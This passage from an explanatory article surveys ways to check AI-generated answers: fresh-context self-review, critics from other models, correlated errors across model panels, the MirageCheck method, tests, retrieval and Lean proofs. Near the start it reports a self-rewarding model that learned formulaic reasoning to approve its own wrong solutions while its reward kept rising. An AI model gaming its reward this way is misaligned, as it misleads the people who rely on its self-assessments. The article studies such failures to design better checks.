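Better instructions for the critic can delay or reduce the problem. *RLSR* (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. With weaker judging prompts, the reward the model gave itself eventually diverged from the results of a formal check. The researchers had to refine the prompt repeatedly to reduce false acceptances, which they needed the formal check to measure.

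Giving the critic a few known answers may prevent a model's accuracy from collapsing when it trains on its own rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that rewarded itself improved at first, then learned to write formulaic reasoning that led it to approve wrong solutions. Its accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. This collapse didn't occur when the critic was given the known answer for just 1% of the training prompts.

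## Making the check more independent of the generator

Training a critic on known answers can give it information that the generator lacks. A builder can also add new information while the system is answering questions. The easiest change is to hide the conversation that led to the answer from the critic. The builder can also use a different model with different training, ask a narrower question that may lead to a new observation, or use a program, a source or a proof checker to get evidence from outside any model.

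### The same model in a fresh context

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much a model gains by reviewing its own work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, including a factual error, a contradiction and a missing function. Reviewers listed the faults they found, and a program matched these to the 150 planted errors by location and keywords.

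Claude found an average of 28% of the planted errors when it reviewed the work in the conversation that had produced it, and 27% in a fresh session where it saw the work but not the original request. The fresh reviews raised slightly fewer false alarms, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The two kinds of review found largely the same errors. A second review in the original conversation did significantly worse than a fresh session.

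Tsui found a much larger benefit from moving planted errors out of the model's own turn. But Tsui's models had to continue from an answer that already contained an error, while Song told Claude to look for faults. A fresh context may help most when the model isn't otherwise prompted to look for faults. It requires one extra review, and it can't correct false information the model has learned.

### A different model

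Song gave the same work to three models from other companies. GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40% of the planted errors per review, depending on whether it saw the original request. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24%. So a critic from another company is no improvement if it is much weaker.

The main comparison allowed two reviews of each piece. One fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found

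56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 57%

Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 errors, or 43%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7 to 22 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two reviews by Claude, so the gain may come partly from using a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

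The models found partly different errors. The overlap between two reviews is the number of errors both found divided by the number either found. For the mixed pair, it was 35/85, or 41%. Across all runs, two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% to 62% on average, and a fresh review by Claude overlapped by 37% to 46% with one by another model. Some of this gap could arise because the models found different numbers of errors.

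The best choice may also depend on the task. On tutorials, every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude did in any condition, while on code a fresh review by Claude scored highest. Outside reviewers also had their own gaps in knowledge. Song used keywords to classify the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms and attributed 9% to the reviewer's training. In most of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist.

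The comparison has some weaknesses. All the errors were planted, and the 57% came from one of the best pairings of runs. In that pairing, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while the error descriptions were in Korean, so the matching program may have missed some of Claude's findings. That would exaggerate the benefit of the second model.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested critics on errors that models had made naturally. They used 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to science questions. They measured each pair of generator and critic by

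verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − generator's accuracy

The gain from a critic is the improvement a system approaches if it keeps sampling until the critic accepts an answer. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of other models in its family, and usually largest when it checked those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

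Training models to reason had a similar effect. It raised the Qwen3 models' average accuracy by 35 points and made them better critics of other families, but worse critics of themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If reasoning models do check as they write, the errors left in their answers are ones they have already missed once.

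Part of this pattern could come from the measure itself. If a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 19 points higher than the generator's own accuracy when the generator is right half the time, but only 5 points higher when it is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself therefore has little room to improve, while the other families it checks include many weaker generators. This limit doesn't explain the rise in false acceptance, which may occur because a strong model's errors are harder for any critic to spot. Jin and colleagues allowed for that difficulty and still found own-error dependence in all six of their models.

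Lu and colleagues also found that critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were similar in meaning to the critics' own. All three kinds of checking helped more with maths and logic than with factual recall.

### Different models share errors

A second model trained on similar text may also have learned, wrongly, that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for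 random choices.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for builders, who would normally choose the most accurate second model they can afford. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because when a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

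The problem persists in newer tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often didn't select it.

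Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel loses when its members share errors. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as *k* correlated ones is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · φ)

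where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. Kohli measured 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. By the same formula, two models are worth 1.44 votes and three are worth 1.68. However many models the builder adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The number of effective votes fell to 1.93 when the panel included only the best model from each company, and to 1.94 when the models reasoned before answering. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

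Many of these sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so a model could be marked wrong on a sentence that people disagreed about. But ambiguity isn't the main cause, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. On a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99.

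*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher estimate, with ten open models worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model therefore adds some independence, but much less than the number of models suggests.

A builder should choose the second critic by testing candidates on the generator's errors, because knowing which company made a critic is a poor guide to which errors it shares with the generator. Each candidate can judge the same saved answers, with its threshold set to accept 90% of the right ones. The best choice is the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers. A third critic should reject the wrong answers that the second still accepts.

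### Asking about one distinguishing detail

A critic can also gain information by examining something the generator overlooked. Asking the model to solve the problem again often fails, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images. Their method, MirageCheck, uses a second answer to identify what to look for. It applies only to answers the critic has already accepted.

Suppose the generator reports a shadow on the left lung, and the critic accepts this. The same model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer, and this time it says the right lung. MirageCheck then takes three steps, each in a fresh context:

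1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "Which lung contains the shadow?"
2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and this question, but neither answer. It records what it observes, and the system saves the observation unchanged.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the original. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

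The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it in the last step. The second answer serves only to identify the detail to check, so it doesn't count as a vote against the original.

Across six models and five datasets, MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the strongest competing method, which has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer. The per-model results show the same gap (44.8% versus 59.4%), but the averages by dataset show a larger one (39.5% versus 58.9%), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Plain self-checking accepted 71.0% of wrong answers.

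MirageCheck also rejects correct answers more often. The table shows this for PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, along with two simpler ways of rejecting more answers.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Random rejection of as many accepted answers as MirageCheck rejects | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
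| Rejection when a second attempt gives a different answer | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

The share of right answers rejected more than doubled, but MirageCheck was much more selective than random rejection. It needed about nine model requests per answer on the two datasets where the researchers counted them. Using nine requests for repeated self-checks and taking the majority verdict gave a false acceptance rate of 76%, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. That comparison covers only the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which every method tested gave a verdict.

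Hiding the answers during the observation also reduced false acceptance, which rose by 3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6) when the model could see them. On MedXpert-QA, however, MirageCheck had slightly lower balanced accuracy than plain self-checking because it rejected many more right answers, even though it accepted far fewer wrong ones.

Models can misjudge a claim even when given the observation that settles it. In another test, Jin and colleagues asked models to judge claims that a marked region was in the left, right, upper or lower half of an image. When they supplied the coordinate that settled the question, only 60% of the models' readable verdicts were right.

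The same approach could work for facts. A critic could ask in a fresh context whether people could drive across the Golden Gate Bridge in 1935, because the answers 1933 and 1937 imply different things about that year. Jin and colleagues note that an earlier method, Chain-of-Verification, similarly has a model write fact-checking questions about a text and answer them in separate contexts. But MirageCheck's results cover only questions that a model can answer from an image. The narrower question about the bridge also helps only if the model knows something that contradicts the answer 1933.

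### Evidence from outside any model

Running a program can expose an error that every model on a panel would miss, because the result doesn't depend on the models' judgment. But it shows only what the code does on the inputs tested, and it can't show that the tests match what the user wanted. If the generator misreads the request and also writes the tests, the program can pass all of them and still do the wrong thing. Even independent tests can be too weak, like the ones that accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs.

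Retrieving a source brings in facts that the generator may never have learned. Dixit and Pandey's Wikipedia-based system raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the FEVER benchmark from 74.5% to 84.7%, though retraining the generator contributed to this gain.

A retrieved passage may support a claim but be wrong or about something else. When Dixit and Pandey reviewed 250 of their system's errors, retrieval failures were the main cause, especially passages about the wrong person, place or thing. Their scoring formula also handles conflicting sources poorly. It rewards the strongest support in any passage and subtracts a penalty only if the strongest contradiction is stronger. If one passage supports the answer 1933 and another contradicts it equally strongly, the penalty is zero.

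A formal proof checker such as Lean gives the strongest guarantee, but only that the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions and definitions. It doesn't check whether the statement means what the author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) is even for every whole number *k*, which someone could mistake for a proof that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in words.

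For example, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports the company's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, reviewers can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, but for the other results they have to check the argument itself. As of 7 October, outside mathematicians have had only a day to review the manuscripts.

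### Choosing by the cost of a missed error

An extra check is worth adding if the harm it prevents is greater than the value it loses. Suppose the system is about to release *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, and the check would reject a share *h* of the right answers and a share *c* of the wrong ones. The check is worthwhile if

*W* · *c* · (harm from a wrong answer) > *R* · *h* · (value of a right answer) + cost of checking

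The critic from the first section accepts 630 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Judging from Jin and colleagues' per-model averages, MirageCheck rejects about 37% of the wrong answers that a plain self-check accepts, and 21% of the right ones. At those rates, it would reject 44 of the 120 wrong answers and 131 of the 630 right ones. Ignoring the cost of the extra requests, MirageCheck is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

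About 87% of the remaining 575 answers would be right, up from 84%. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should release only answers with more than a 95% chance of being right, so this check alone isn't enough.

For a low-stakes use such as suggesting trivia answers, checking in a fresh context may be enough. When a missed error would mean hours of rework, as in code or documentation, a second model can be worth using if it has caught enough of the generator's errors in testing. When an error could injure someone or can't be undone, the builder should add an outside check of the claim that matters most and have a person review anything that check can't settle.
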